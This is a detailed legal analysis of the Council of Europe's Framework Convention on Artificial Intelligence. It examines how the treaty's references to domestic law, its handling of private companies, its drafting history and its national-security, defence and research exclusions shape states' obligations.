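Most of the Convention's duties begin with the words "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". Under Article 1(2), these may be "legislative, administrative or other measures", including general ones that apply regardless of the technology used. A government therefore doesn't need a statute about AI. If its equality law forbids employers to reject applicants because of their sex, and its courts would apply that law to an employer who used screening software, that law can count as a measure under Article 10.

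A state can rely on the word "maintain" only if it already has adequate measures. According to paragraph 41 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, Article 4 requires governments to take stock of their human rights rules and ensure that these are "sufficient and effective to respond to the evolving artificial intelligence landscape". A state with no AI law therefore has at least the new task of comparing its general laws with the Convention and filling the gaps.

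Switzerland, which has no general AI law, made this comparison before it decided to ratify. In 2019 a working group of government departments concluded that existing legislation was sufficient. In 2024 the Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) found in its *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* that Swiss law applies fully to AI but would allow only partial adoption of the Convention. The office saw a need to add rules on transparency, assessing effects on fundamental rights, and supervision. Moving closer to the AI Act would have required far more legislation.

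The Bundesamt für Justiz's briefing papers for a workshop, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), give an example from Swiss data protection law. That law already requires companies and federal agencies to assess the impact of data processing that poses a high risk to people's personality or fundamental rights. It does not directly punish failure to do so, but the data protection commissioner can order an assessment and threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs. The office concluded that these assessments do not satisfy Article 16 on their own, because they miss AI systems that process no personal data and do not necessarily cover rights such as protection from discrimination, particularly in the private sector.

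This is fairly good evidence that Article 16 has some depth. The Swiss lawyers compared their law with a list of specific requirements, including documentation, monitoring and repeated assessment, and found that the law fell short. Their finding is weaker evidence about other countries, since a government less interested in the Convention could read the same list more generously.

The Swiss government is also using the freedom the wording allows. In February 2025 it decided to ratify the Convention, keep any legislative changes as sector-specific as possible, and rely partly on legally non-binding measures, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council signed Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives the end of 2026 as the date for preparing the amendments. In late October, Inside IT's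 *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported that a survey would show where Swiss authorities use AI and where the risks lie.

Article 6 also concerns method. Each Party "shall implement" the principles in Articles 7 to 13, such as transparency, accountability and reliability, in a way that is "appropriate to its domestic legal system" and to its other duties under the Convention. A country where judges develop much of the law could rely on court decisions to hold developers accountable, while another might write a code. A state with no AI law would still have to implement the principles. Its other duties under the Convention also limit its choice of method, since one that suited national tradition but left people unable to complain would conflict with Article 14.

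Article 26(2) also refers to national law, though less obviously. It requires that oversight bodies be able to supervise compliance with the Convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". On the most natural reading, these bodies check whether a ministry follows the national rules that implement the Convention, not whether those rules go far enough. For example, if a government implements the transparency principle with a one-page circular, the oversight body checks compliance with the circular.

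Article 16(4) requires even less, leaving each state to decide on bans. The Bundesamt für Justiz points out that the Swiss constitution already forbids public authorities from interfering with fundamental rights without a legal basis, and from violating the core of a right at all. A statutory ban on AI uses that the constitution forbids would therefore be largely symbolic. The constitutional rule does not apply to private companies, so parliament would need to pass an explicit ban to stop them from using emotion recognition, for example.

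### References that supply the content of a duty

Several articles of the convention name domestic and international law together. Article 4 requires each Party to ensure that AI activities are consistent with human rights obligations "as enshrined in applicable international law and in its domestic law". A state with no AI law would have to ensure, for instance, that police use of facial recognition respects the privacy rights in its constitution and in the treaties it has joined, as it already had to before the convention.

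For this reason, the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that Article 4 adds little. The provision does not specify what human rights law requires of AI systems, which is the difficult question. In 2020, a Council of Europe feasibility study had identified this lack of concrete obligations as one of the gaps that a new treaty could fill.

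Stoyanova also criticises the Explanatory Report for describing the human rights duty as an "obligation of result", meaning that a state must achieve an outcome but may choose how. When a state has a duty to protect people from harm, courts consider whether the government knew or should have known about the risk and whether it was reasonable to expect it to act, so not every injury is a breach. The objection is persuasive for accidents and misuse but weaker for the content of legislation, because a statute that permits what a treaty forbids fails to achieve the required outcome however hard the government tried.

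Article 10(1) requires measures to ensure that AI activities respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination "as provided under applicable international and domestic law". Suppose a public housing agency uses software that gives low priority to applicants from certain postcodes, most of whom belong to one ethnic group. If national law covers this kind of indirect discrimination, the government has to make that law effective when software ranks applicants. If national law does not cover it but a treaty the state has joined does, the treaty supplies the standard. If neither covers it, Article 10(1) does not add a prohibition, because the drafters meant to refer to existing human rights law.

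The second paragraph of Article 10 is more ambitious. Each Party "undertakes" to adopt or maintain measures aimed at overcoming inequalities, "in line with its applicable domestic and international human rights obligations". According to the Explanatory Report, governments should go beyond prohibiting less favourable treatment and address structural and historical inequalities, but only as far as those obligations permit. Domestic law can therefore limit what the paragraph requires. A government whose constitution forbids racial preferences would not have to order the housing agency to favour a disadvantaged group, though it could still require the agency to test its software for bias. Stoyanova notes that the July 2023 draft only "called upon" states to act on inequality. Negotiators later strengthened the verb but kept the reference to national obligations.

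The reference to existing law in Article 11(a) limits the duty less. States must protect privacy and personal data, "including through" applicable laws, standards and frameworks, so existing law is one means among others. A state with no data protection law would therefore have to introduce some protection. The Explanatory Report confirms that the article requires measures to protect privacy, but not any particular kind of regulation.

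Article 15(1) requires effective procedural protection, "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", for anyone whose human rights are significantly affected by an AI system. The Explanatory Report treats this as a duty to keep existing guarantees effective when AI is involved. If a country's law entitles welfare claimants to a hearing, an agency cannot satisfy that law by holding a hearing where no official can explain or change the software's decision.

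The duty is less clear if the law has never given claimants a hearing. A government could argue that there is no guarantee to preserve, but the word "effective" sets a standard of its own. The Explanatory Report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of what effective guarantees should include. The state would probably have to provide some way to correct a wrong decision, especially if a human rights treaty already protected the interest at stake. But the article does not clearly oblige it to create the hearing its law lacks.

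The reference to domestic law in Article 18 adds protection. Each Party must take account of the needs of children and people with disabilities "in accordance with its domestic law and applicable international obligations". The drafters included domestic law to cover states that have not ratified the UN treaties on these two groups but have similar laws of their own. Without that reference, such a state could have argued that it had no relevant obligations.

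### Remedies only where another obligation requires them

Article 14(1), on remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, has the most restrictive wording. A state has to make remedies available only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", and only in a way "consistent with its domestic legal system". Article 14(1) therefore requires a remedy only where another international obligation already does.

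For most states, this condition weakens the duty less than it seems to. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights both require effective remedies for violations of the rights they protect, and the drafters of the AI Convention deliberately used the same terminology. Even without an AI law, a state that belongs to either treaty must already give a remedy to someone whose rights a government algorithm has violated. The condition matters when neither treaty applies. For instance, a government that believes these treaties protect only people on its own territory could deny that it owes any remedy under Article 14(1) to people its systems harm abroad.

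Article 14(2) asks more of a state with no AI law. It requires measures to ensure that:

- someone documents relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, and provides it to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected;
- the information is sufficient for those people to contest decisions that the system made or substantially informed;
- they have an effective possibility of complaining to the authorities.

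A general right of appeal would not meet these requirements if the welfare agency kept no record of how its software had scored claimants. The government would have to order the agency to keep one, by statute or other means.

A government might argue that the list applies only where paragraph 1 requires a remedy, because the list begins "With the aim of supporting paragraph 1". This argument is not very strong, because that phrase describes a purpose and the words that follow, "shall adopt or maintain measures", are unconditional.

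A government that wanted to do little would find the thresholds more useful. The Explanatory Report lets each Party decide which systems "significantly affect" human rights and which decisions a system has "substantially informed". If officials formally approve every score, a ministry could claim that the software only assists them. Stoyanova objects that the threshold creates two classes of human rights harm, although human rights law generally requires a remedy for minor interferences as well as serious ones. A state's other treaties still require those remedies, but the Convention does not guarantee the records that people would need to seek them.

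### Two lines of argument in the Explanatory Report

The Explanatory Report contains support both for a government that wants to change nothing and for its critics. Paragraphs 17 to 21 accept existing measures as readily as new ones, including guidance, circulars and other measures without legal force. Paragraph 13 denies any intention to create "new human rights or human rights obligations". But under paragraph 40, references to domestic law do not exempt a state from its international obligations, and under paragraph 126, all such references should apply only where domestic law provides "a higher standard of human rights protection than applicable international law".

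Much of the conflict disappears because paragraphs 17 to 21 concern the form of a measure, while paragraph 40 concerns the standard it must meet. A circular may be enough if officials follow it and it gives people the protection that the Convention requires. If officials ignore it, the government has adopted a measure but has not complied with the Convention.

Paragraph 13 is also narrower than it first appears, because the same sentence describes the Convention as "setting out various legally binding obligations" to help put existing human rights duties into effect. Paragraph 101 refers to "specific new obligations" in the article on remedies. Requiring a welfare agency to document its software may well create a new duty for the agency, even though it gives claimants no new human right.

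Paragraph 126 is harder to accept in full. It fits Articles 4, 10(1) and 15(1), which refer to international and domestic law together. A state must respect both, so its domestic law can add to the protection its treaties require but cannot reduce it. The paragraph does not fit Articles 6 and 14(1), which refer to the "domestic legal system". It would make little sense for a state to choose methods appropriate to its legal system only when its law was more protective than international law. The drafters may have meant to exclude these two articles, since paragraph 126 mentions "domestic law" and not legal systems, but they did not say so.

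Because the Explanatory Report is not binding, paragraph 126 cannot settle the matter alone. Stoyanova thinks the report can be used to interpret the treaty, either as part of its context or as supplementary material. Supplementary material can confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity, but it cannot replace clear wording. Lawyers would normally also look at the negotiating record, but the Council of Europe keeps governments' positions confidential. In 1965 it declined to publish the preparatory work on its treaties and agreed that explanatory reports would be appropriate instead. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether delegations bargained hard over paragraph 126 or few of them noticed it.

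Even without paragraph 126, the Convention's text supports the stricter view of the standard. Its stated aim is to make AI activities "fully consistent" with human rights, and it would do little to achieve this if each state's own law determined whether that state had complied. The more permissive view is right about form, since a state with no AI law can comply without passing one, but that state cannot treat the absence of any relevant protection as compliance. This also weakens the argument that such a state has no duty to perform, and so does not need to use its domestic law as an excuse for non-performance, which Article 27 of the Vienna Convention forbids. The Explanatory Report expressly rejects that excuse for Article 18.

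Article 14(1) remains an exception. Its main limit depends on a state's international obligations, so the paragraphs about domestic law do not affect it.

### No compulsory way to settle the argument

A government that prefers the permissive reading can keep to it, because Article 29 requires the Parties to negotiate but does not let one take another to a court or tribunal without that other Party's agreement. If one Party relied on a circular to satisfy Article 16 and another thought it inadequate, the first could negotiate in good faith, continue to disagree, and leave the circular unchanged.

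References to international law partly make up for this. When Article 4 or 14 relies on rights that the European Convention on Human Rights protects, a person in a Council of Europe state can take a claim about those rights to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding. Stoyanova observes that the court often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets that convention. It might therefore use the AI Convention to determine what protection of private life requires when software makes the decision. It could not, however, rule that a state had breached the AI Convention itself.

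That route is weakest for the duties the AI Convention adds, such as documenting and monitoring risks. A claimant would have to show that a missing record contributed to the violation of a right, which can be difficult without it. Claimants also cannot use the route against signatories outside the Council of Europe, such as Canada and Japan.

### Similar wording in texts that bind nobody

Deference to national circumstances has a different effect in a text without legal force, such as HUDERIA. The committee that negotiated the AI Convention developed this method of assessing AI systems' risks and impacts to help states apply Article 16. The Bundesamt für Justiz describes it as relatively detailed but non-binding, and each state may adapt it freely.

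| Text | Phrase | What it qualifies | Legal duty if the phrase were deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Convention, Article 6 | "appropriate to its domestic legal system" | How a state implements the principles | The same principles, with less choice of method |
| AI Convention, Article 14(1) | "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" | Whether a state must provide a remedy | A remedy for any human rights violation resulting from AI |
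| AI Convention, Article 15(1) | "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law" | Which guarantees people receive | Effective guarantees, with their content left open |
| HUDERIA | Free adaptation by each state | How a state assesses risks | None |

Deleting the phrase from Article 14(1) would create a duty, but withdrawing the freedom to adapt HUDERIA would not, because states do not have to use the method. The OECD, UNESCO and G7 texts on AI do not bind governments either, so a reference in them to national circumstances could not reduce a legal duty. Such a reference can still serve a political purpose by letting a government with no plans for an AI law endorse a text alongside the EU without suggesting that it will follow the EU's example. It also makes the text less useful for putting political pressure on governments, since one that does nothing can cite its national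 circumstances.

A text without legal force can also be more precise than a treaty. A government that adopted HUDERIA in full would probably do more than Article 16 requires.

### Arguments for and against flexible duties

A framework convention is a type of treaty that sets broad principles and leaves much of the implementation to states. According to Stoyanova, the 2020 feasibility study gave three reasons for choosing one: detailed duties were premature, more states were likely to accept general ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The Explanatory Report adds that legal systems differ. A rule requiring every country to create an AI regulator, for instance, would suit some countries but duplicate existing regulators in others.

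The argument about legal diversity justifies "adopt or maintain" and Article 6 quite well, because both leave the duty in place. It does not explain the limit in Article 14(1), because countries could have provided remedies through different courts and procedures without making the duty depend on their other treaties.

Flexible wording may also have saved time. The Convention was adopted in May 2024, less than two years after the first published draft in June 2022, but how much the wording contributed to that speed cannot be determined because the record is confidential. The evidence on participation is mixed. States with very different approaches to AI have signed, including Japan, Switzerland and the United States, but only the EU has ratified, so flexible duties have not yet been enough to bring the Convention into force.

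Supporters can also argue that general duties are a first step. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the Conference of the Parties can consider additions and amendments. But the Convention sets no date for either, and any amendment would need every Party's acceptance. A separate protocol for willing states seems a more realistic way to add detail.

Precise rules also leave room for discretion, as Stoyanova shows by comparing the Convention with the AI Act. The AI Act lists software for examining asylum claims as a high-risk use, but exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only "a narrow procedural task", which can be difficult to judge. The Convention has no such categories, so a state cannot exclude asylum software from Article 16 by classifying it as low-risk, although it can choose lighter measures. Stoyanova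 concludes that abstract wording does not necessarily mean weaker regulation. This is true of the range of systems covered, but a company or inspector still learns much more from the AI Act about what to do.

One of the two main complaints about flexible wording is that it doesn't require states to change anything. The Swiss analysis is the best evidence against this, since Switzerland found that it needed new rules even though its data protection and constitutional law were already developed. The complaint is more convincing for Articles 4 and 10(1), which largely repeat duties that states already had. The Council of Europe wrote a more specific rule in its modernised data protection convention, which gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views considered. A state whose law lacked that right would have to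 change its law to comply.

The other complaint, that nobody can check compliance, is stronger. Outsiders can see whether a licence or published register required by a treaty exists, but when a treaty accepts any combination of statutes, court decisions and circulars, they have to find out which measures a government relies on and then judge whether these work. National reports could make this easier, but the Conference of the Parties has yet to decide what they must contain. A useful report would name the measure that carries out each article and state how many people had used the complaint procedures. Under a looser format, a government could report only that its existing law was sufficient.

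## The choice over private companies, and what the drafting removed

A government that relies on existing law to carry out the Convention does not have to say which law it is relying on. Article 3(1)(b) requires slightly more openness about private companies, because each Party must declare whether it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". The earliest drafts did not offer this choice, and they gave people specific rights that the final text lacks, such as human review of a decision made by an AI system. The published drafts show when these provisions disappeared, but not always who wanted them removed.

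### Which companies the choice covers

Under Article 3(1)(a), states must apply the Convention to companies that act on their behalf. If a city pays a firm to run software that flags suspicious benefit claims, the Convention applies as it would if city officials ran the software themselves. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report extends this to private providers of public services and to public procurement. Stoyanova links the rule to the general law of state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for the conduct of a company that exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its control.

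The boundary of this category is uncertain because lawyers disagree about what counts as a public power. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that a state keeps its human rights duties when it hands a service to a private body. Stoyanova mentions one possible test: whether the state has historically performed the function. A private prison would meet that test almost anywhere, but a private hospital that treats publicly insured patients might meet it only in some countries.

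Article 3(1)(b) covers all other companies, including banks, employers, social media platforms and most AI developers. Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from their activities in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. A Party that chooses to apply the Convention to these companies takes on Chapters II to VI, which contain the principles and the duties on remedies and risk management. If it chooses other measures, it only has to address the risks. According to the Explanatory Report, acknowledging a risk is not enough, but a government does not have to pass new legislation and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". A Party may not use this freedom to limit its existing human rights obligations.

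Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, since a government has a wide choice of means under both. The difference is clearer for the Convention's more specific duties. Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to reject job applicants, and the software significantly affects their human rights. A Party that applies Chapters II to VI to companies must secure the documentation, information and complaint procedure that Article 14(2) requires. A Party that takes other measures could promote an industry code on fair hiring and argue that the code addressed the risk even if no applicant received information. If most employers ignored the code, another government might reply that it did not address the risk, but that government could cite only the general words of Article 3.

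### The declarations so far

According to the Dutch Treaty Database, three signatories had made declarations by October 2026. Norway declared when it signed in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine declared when it signed in May 2025 that it would take other appropriate measures. The EU declared when it ratified in May 2026 that it would apply the principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act, and that other EU law might contribute.

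The other 18 signatories can wait to choose until they ratify. They include the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, so nobody yet knows which option will apply to most of the industry.

The Explanatory Report gives legal certainty and transparency as the reasons for requiring declarations. Ukraine's declaration provides little of either, because it repeats the wording of Article 3 without naming any measures. The EU's declaration is much more informative but may leave a gap. It covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there, while the Convention covers AI systems from design onwards. A company that trained a model in France and sold it only in Brazil might fall outside both the declaration and the AI Act, though data protection law could still apply to the training.

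Parties may amend their declarations at any time. According to the Explanatory Report, the drafters expected governments that chose other measures to develop their approaches as their regulation of the private sector evolved. The Convention does not require this or set a date for it. Parties can amend in either direction, so Norway could switch to other measures if a later government found the principles too burdensome. Under Article 23, the Conference of the Parties can discuss the effects of declarations, and these discussions are the most likely source of pressure on a government to move from voluntary measures to binding ones.

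### What changed between the drafts

Four earlier versions of the text are public. The chair of the negotiating committee proposed the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022) in June 2022. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) dates from January 2023 and became public in February. A consolidated working draft followed in July, and the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) in December. Backer's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Framework Convention* (2024) reproduced the December text. The committee finished its work in March 2024, and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE, 2024) printed the resulting text as an appendix.

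| Version | Private companies | Human review | Knowing that one is dealing with an AI | Access to records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered expressly, like public bodies | A right | A right | A right, on grounds set by domestic law |
| January 2023 | Covered expressly | A right, in accordance with domestic law | A right, in accordance with domestic law | No right; states ensure recording and, where appropriate, communication |
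| July 2023 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A right, unless the fact is obvious | No right; information goes to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the person |
| December 2023 | Three competing options | Mentioned as important, but not a right | A duty on states to ensure notification, or to seek to | As in July, with much of the wording unsettled |
| Final text, 2024 | Each Party chooses | Not mentioned | A duty on states to seek to ensure notification, as appropriate | Much as in July, for systems that significantly affect human rights |

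Stoyanova attributes most of these removals to the July 2023 draft, which did remove human review and the express mention of companies. But the right of access to records was already gone by January 2023, and the right to know that one is dealing with an AI survived until after July, as Stoyanova acknowledges in a footnote. The weakening therefore happened over at least three rounds.

The drafting also removed other provisions. The June 2022 draft banned public authorities from using biometrics to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions. It also banned social scoring that led to certain kinds of unfair treatment in access to essential services. The January 2023 draft had no article on prohibited practices. The December draft included bracketed wording on protecting whistleblowers and the environment, but neither subject has an article in the final Convention.

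The early rights were also weaker than they look in the table. Under Article 7(5) of the June 2022 draft, domestic law governed how people could exercise these rights and on what grounds. Article 8 let governments restrict them for reasons including national security and the country's economic well-being. A government could have confined human review to a few kinds of decision, but it would still have had to offer some right to review.

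Stoyanova describes the first two drafts as regulating private actors directly. Like most treaties, they would have bound only states, but they applied "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The June 2022 draft also required governments to make the providers and users of riskier systems take preventive measures. The January 2023 draft treated the two sectors somewhat differently. It required AI in public decision-making to be fully compatible with the state's human rights obligations. For services such as housing, employment and finance, it required compatibility with existing law only to the extent that the law already obliged the public bodies and companies involved to respect human rights.

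The July draft applied to any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights. On an ordinary reading, this still included a bank's credit-scoring software. The draft no longer contained the explicit statement that the sector made no difference, and by December the negotiators had three options in front of them:

- Option A kept the July wording, with no distinction between sectors.
- Option B applied the Convention to public authorities and those acting for them, and had each Party take "appropriate steps" to realise it in respect of private entities.
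- Option C covered all activities, but had each Party address risks from private entities "progressively", in accordance with the Convention's requirements.

The final text has the structure of Option B and borrows the idea of addressing risks from Option C. Supporters of Option A lost a good deal in this compromise. The text is stricter than Option C about timing, because it drops "progressively" and the duty applies at once. It is looser about content, because governments that declare other measures must conform to the Convention's object and purpose instead of its requirements.

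### Who wanted the changes

The record does not show which governments were behind most of these changes. In February 2023 the committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, objected to leaks that had revealed the positions of particular delegations. The committee later sent several outstanding issues to informal meetings of its drafting group between June and December 2023, when the right to know became a duty to notify. Even observers had to be careful about their sources. In April, Global Partners Digital, an observer to the committee, predicted in *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) that the treaty could "radically drive up protections on human rights", and stressed that it had used only public documents.

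In the July draft, the articles on scope, remedies and procedural safeguards all carried the asterisk for provisions not yet discussed. The chair wrote them after the committee's first reading of the previous draft, so they probably reflect what delegations said during that reading. They do not show that most governments had asked to remove the right to human review.

Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, cites reports from the news site Euractiv that the United States asked for a closed drafting group so that countries' positions would not become public, which shut civil society out of the drafting. Statewatch's page, *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the United Kingdom, unlike several other delegations, did not ask for the treaty to cover the private sector, and that this seemed to match the American position. Global Governance Institute's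 *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes concern that the effort would collapse after the United States appealed for an exemption for private companies.

These accounts agree and fit the dispute visible in the December draft, so the American role on companies is quite likely. But they are second-hand, and Statewatch made at least one mistake, describing the June 2022 draft as covering only the public sector. The United States also had no vote. The committee's terms of reference, which Backer reproduces, let it attend only as an observer state, like Canada and Japan. Its influence came from the value of its signature. Euractiv's anonymous sources said the Council of Europe's secretariat had a diplomatic interest in obtaining that signature, but European governments still had to decide that getting it justified the concession on companies.

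The best direct evidence on the individual rights concerns Japan. Statewatch published the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a restricted document with comments from seven member states and Japan. The Japanese government called a long list of provisions "too ambitious" and doubted that they were feasible, including the paragraphs on human review and the right to know, as well as the bans. All three later disappeared or became weaker. The comments show that at least one non-European government wanted such changes, but not that Japan's objection was decisive. Japan also found the draft's scope unclear and too broad, but did not mention companies.

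The same document shows caution among European governments. Switzerland wanted the treaty to build on existing law, distinguish between public and private responsibilities, and give states as much leeway as possible in designing national mechanisms. Sweden worried about the administrative burden of risk assessments. It also asked why the draft required "all necessary" preventive measures and not, for instance, "sufficient" ones. The July 2023 draft used the word "sufficient". Türkiye, by contrast, argued that a binding treaty should deal with the issues in more detail. Microsoft welcomed the aim of narrowing the gap between public and private sector requirements, so not every large company was pressing for an exemption.

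The EU's negotiating directives show that it wanted the Convention to match the unfinished AI Act, which explains some of the wording but little of the weakening. The July draft's exception for cases where the use of AI is obvious closely follows the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. That proposal required providers to inform people that they were dealing with an AI system but gave people no right to be told, and the Convention later moved towards the same approach. However, the AI Act binds companies directly, so matching it would have been a reason to cover them fully. EU law also already gave people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

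The EU may have affected the outcome more by its absence. According to Euractiv, the Commission wrote to member states in August 2022 telling them not to engage further in the negotiations. Malta and Sweden are the only EU members in the compilation of comments from that September, so any other EU governments that would have defended the stronger draft were largely silent when the committee first collected views. The Commission later led a delegation that included staff from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, but their presence does not show what the EU argued for in the negotiations.

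Another explanation is that the rights did not suit the type of treaty. The 2020 feasibility study had associated individual rights with an ordinary convention, not a framework convention. Stoyanova treats the choice between them as important for what followed, and the drafts support this. The titles of the first two had the word "Framework" in square brackets because the question was open, but the July 2023 title had no brackets. In the same draft, the article on the treaty's purpose changed from "principles, rules and rights" to "principles and obligations".

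This explains the loss of human review better than any single government's objection. It is a weaker explanation for the right to know, which the July draft kept under its new title. It does not explain the choice over companies at all, because a broad principle can apply to a bank as easily as to a ministry. The most plausible cause of that change is still pressure from outside Europe, together with European governments' willingness to accept it.

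The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, a report by CAIDP, an advocacy group that observed the negotiations. PACE recalled that it had always wanted a binding instrument to include private actors, and had called in 2020 for democratic oversight of their activities.

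### Whether abstract duties are weaker

Stoyanova agrees that the drafting lowered the concrete level of protection, but argues that abstract duties need not be weaker where companies are concerned either. This argument is based on a comparison with the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds only states but obliges them to protect people from harm by private actors, including through preventive measures. Article 3(1)(b) creates a similar duty for AI.

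The comparison is fair for the form of the duty, but the European Convention on Human Rights became demanding because a court with compulsory jurisdiction spent decades deciding what its short phrases required in particular cases. The AI Convention has no such court, so a Party that relies on voluntary measures will mostly judge for itself whether they are adequate.

Abstract wording does more harm where the earlier draft named something a person could ask for. A tenant rejected by a letting agency's software could have invoked a right to human review under a law implementing the June 2022 draft. Under the final text, the tenant would have to argue that "effective procedural guarantees" include human review. Even that argument might be unavailable if the tenant's government had declared other measures for companies, because the phrase comes from Chapter IV, which the government would not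 have undertaken to apply to letting agencies. Stoyanova's point is therefore stronger for the duty to manage risks, which benefits from open-ended wording, than for the lost rights.

### Whether deference caused the weakening or recorded it

The order of events suggests that deferential clauses did not cause the loss of the individual rights. Those rights were already subject to domestic law in June 2022, and the January 2023 draft repeated "in accordance with its domestic law" in article after article. If that had satisfied the reluctant governments, the rights would have survived in a diluted form. Japan objected to human review even though the draft left the grounds for it to domestic law, and six months after the January draft the right was gone. Because this concession failed, the drafters removed the rights outright, while references to domestic law remained in the final text.

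The civil society groups that commented on the drafts generally asked for stronger rights, so they at least seem to have thought the rights worth having. The deferential wording may have made the rights look too empty to fight for, but no public document supports this.

The choice over companies is different, because the clause lets a government do less than the first two drafts required. Here too the disagreement came before the clause. By December 2023 the negotiators had three incompatible versions of the scope, and the United States and the EU probably would not both have signed unless governments could differ. The likely alternatives were that the United States would refuse to sign a treaty covering companies, or that the treaty would leave companies out. Article 3(1)(b) is stronger than a treaty limited to the public sector, since every Party must do something about private AI, but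 weaker than a treaty with full coverage and fewer states. Which comparison is fairer depends on whether the governments that wanted flexibility eventually ratify.

A clause written to accommodate a few governments is open to all the others, so it could lower obligations further than the original disagreement did. It did not reduce the commitments of Norway and the EU, because they declared that they would apply the principles anyway. The effect on Ukraine is less clear. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, but it is a candidate for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act on joining, so it might well have accepted full coverage of companies if the Convention had offered nothing else. Albania, Moldova and Montenegro are also candidates and have not yet declared. If they choose other appropriate measures too, the clause will have reduced the commitments of states that were already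 moving towards stricter law.

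## Exclusions for national security, defence, research and federal states

A Party that declares "other appropriate measures" for private companies still has to address the risks those companies create. But for national security, defence and most research, the rest of Article 3 lets Parties do nothing under the Convention. A treaty that defers to another agreement still covers the subject, so its own duties can apply if that agreement ends or has a gap. These exclusions leave no such fallback, so the Convention requires nothing of a government that buys a targeting system for its army, even if no other treaty deals with such systems.

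### What Article 3 leaves out

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, but it may choose to apply it to, for example, its intelligence service. The text adds an "understanding" that such activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the Party's democratic institutions. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, a security measure that interferes with a human right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and, where the applicable treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate.

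It is unclear what follows if a Party ignores this understanding. If respect for human rights is a condition of the exclusion, a state whose intelligence service violates those rights loses the exclusion, and any failure by the service to assess its software then also breaches the Convention. If the understanding only recalls existing duties, the state has breached only its human rights treaties. The second reading fits the wording better, because the drafters wrote "provided that" in Article 33 when they wanted a condition.

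Article 3(4), on defence, includes no such understanding. Matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention", a phrase the drafters adapted from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949. The Explanatory Report adds that international law still covers military AI. Neither the Convention nor the report defines "matters relating to", which could be important outside combat. If an army's recruitment software rejected applicants from one ethnic group, the defence ministry could argue that recruitment is a defence matter, and an applicant could argue that it is ordinary public employment.

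Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A trial of benefit-scoring software on real claimants is therefore still covered. Because the Convention covers only activities with that potential anyway, the exclusion is narrower than it seems. It mainly affects risky work other than testing, such as collecting people's photographs to train a model, though data protection law would still apply to the photographs.

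The research exclusion is also temporary for most systems. Under the Explanatory Report, if a system reaches users, its design and development should in principle also comply with the Convention. A developer that plans a release therefore has a reason to keep records from the start. Article 25 also requires Parties to exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that have arisen in research.

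### The AI Act's exclusions

Article 2 of the AI Act leaves out much the same subjects, but draws the lines differently.

| Subject | Convention | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| National security | A Party need not apply it, as far as the activity relates to its national security interests | Excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for national security |
| Defence | Excluded | Excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military or defence purposes |
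| Research and development before release | Excluded, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Excluded, apart from testing in real-world conditions |
| Systems built and used solely for scientific research | No separate exclusion | Excluded |
| Private individuals' personal use | No separate exclusion | No duties for the user |

Neither covers weapons, software that only an intelligence service uses, or laboratory work that does not affect the public. South Korea's AI law also exempts systems used solely for defence or national security. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a September 2026 side event at arms talks in Geneva that compared the South Korean and EU laws and had "security exceptions" in its title.

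National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaties. In its April 2026 decision approving the Convention, the Council of the EU therefore told the European Commission not to take any position on national security activities at the Conference of the Parties. Since the member states are not joining the Convention themselves, the conference will receive no official information about security uses of AI in 27 countries.

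### A model that police and an intelligence service share

Suppose a government buys a face recognition model. Its police use the model to identify robbery suspects, and its intelligence service uses it to track suspected spies.

The Convention covers the police. The Explanatory Report keeps "all regular law enforcement activities" in scope, including those against threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. So for police use, the government has to document the system, assess its risks and give people a way to complain. The Convention requires none of this for the intelligence service's searches. A terrorism investigation could fall into either category, and the government will normally decide which, since no other body classifies the case.

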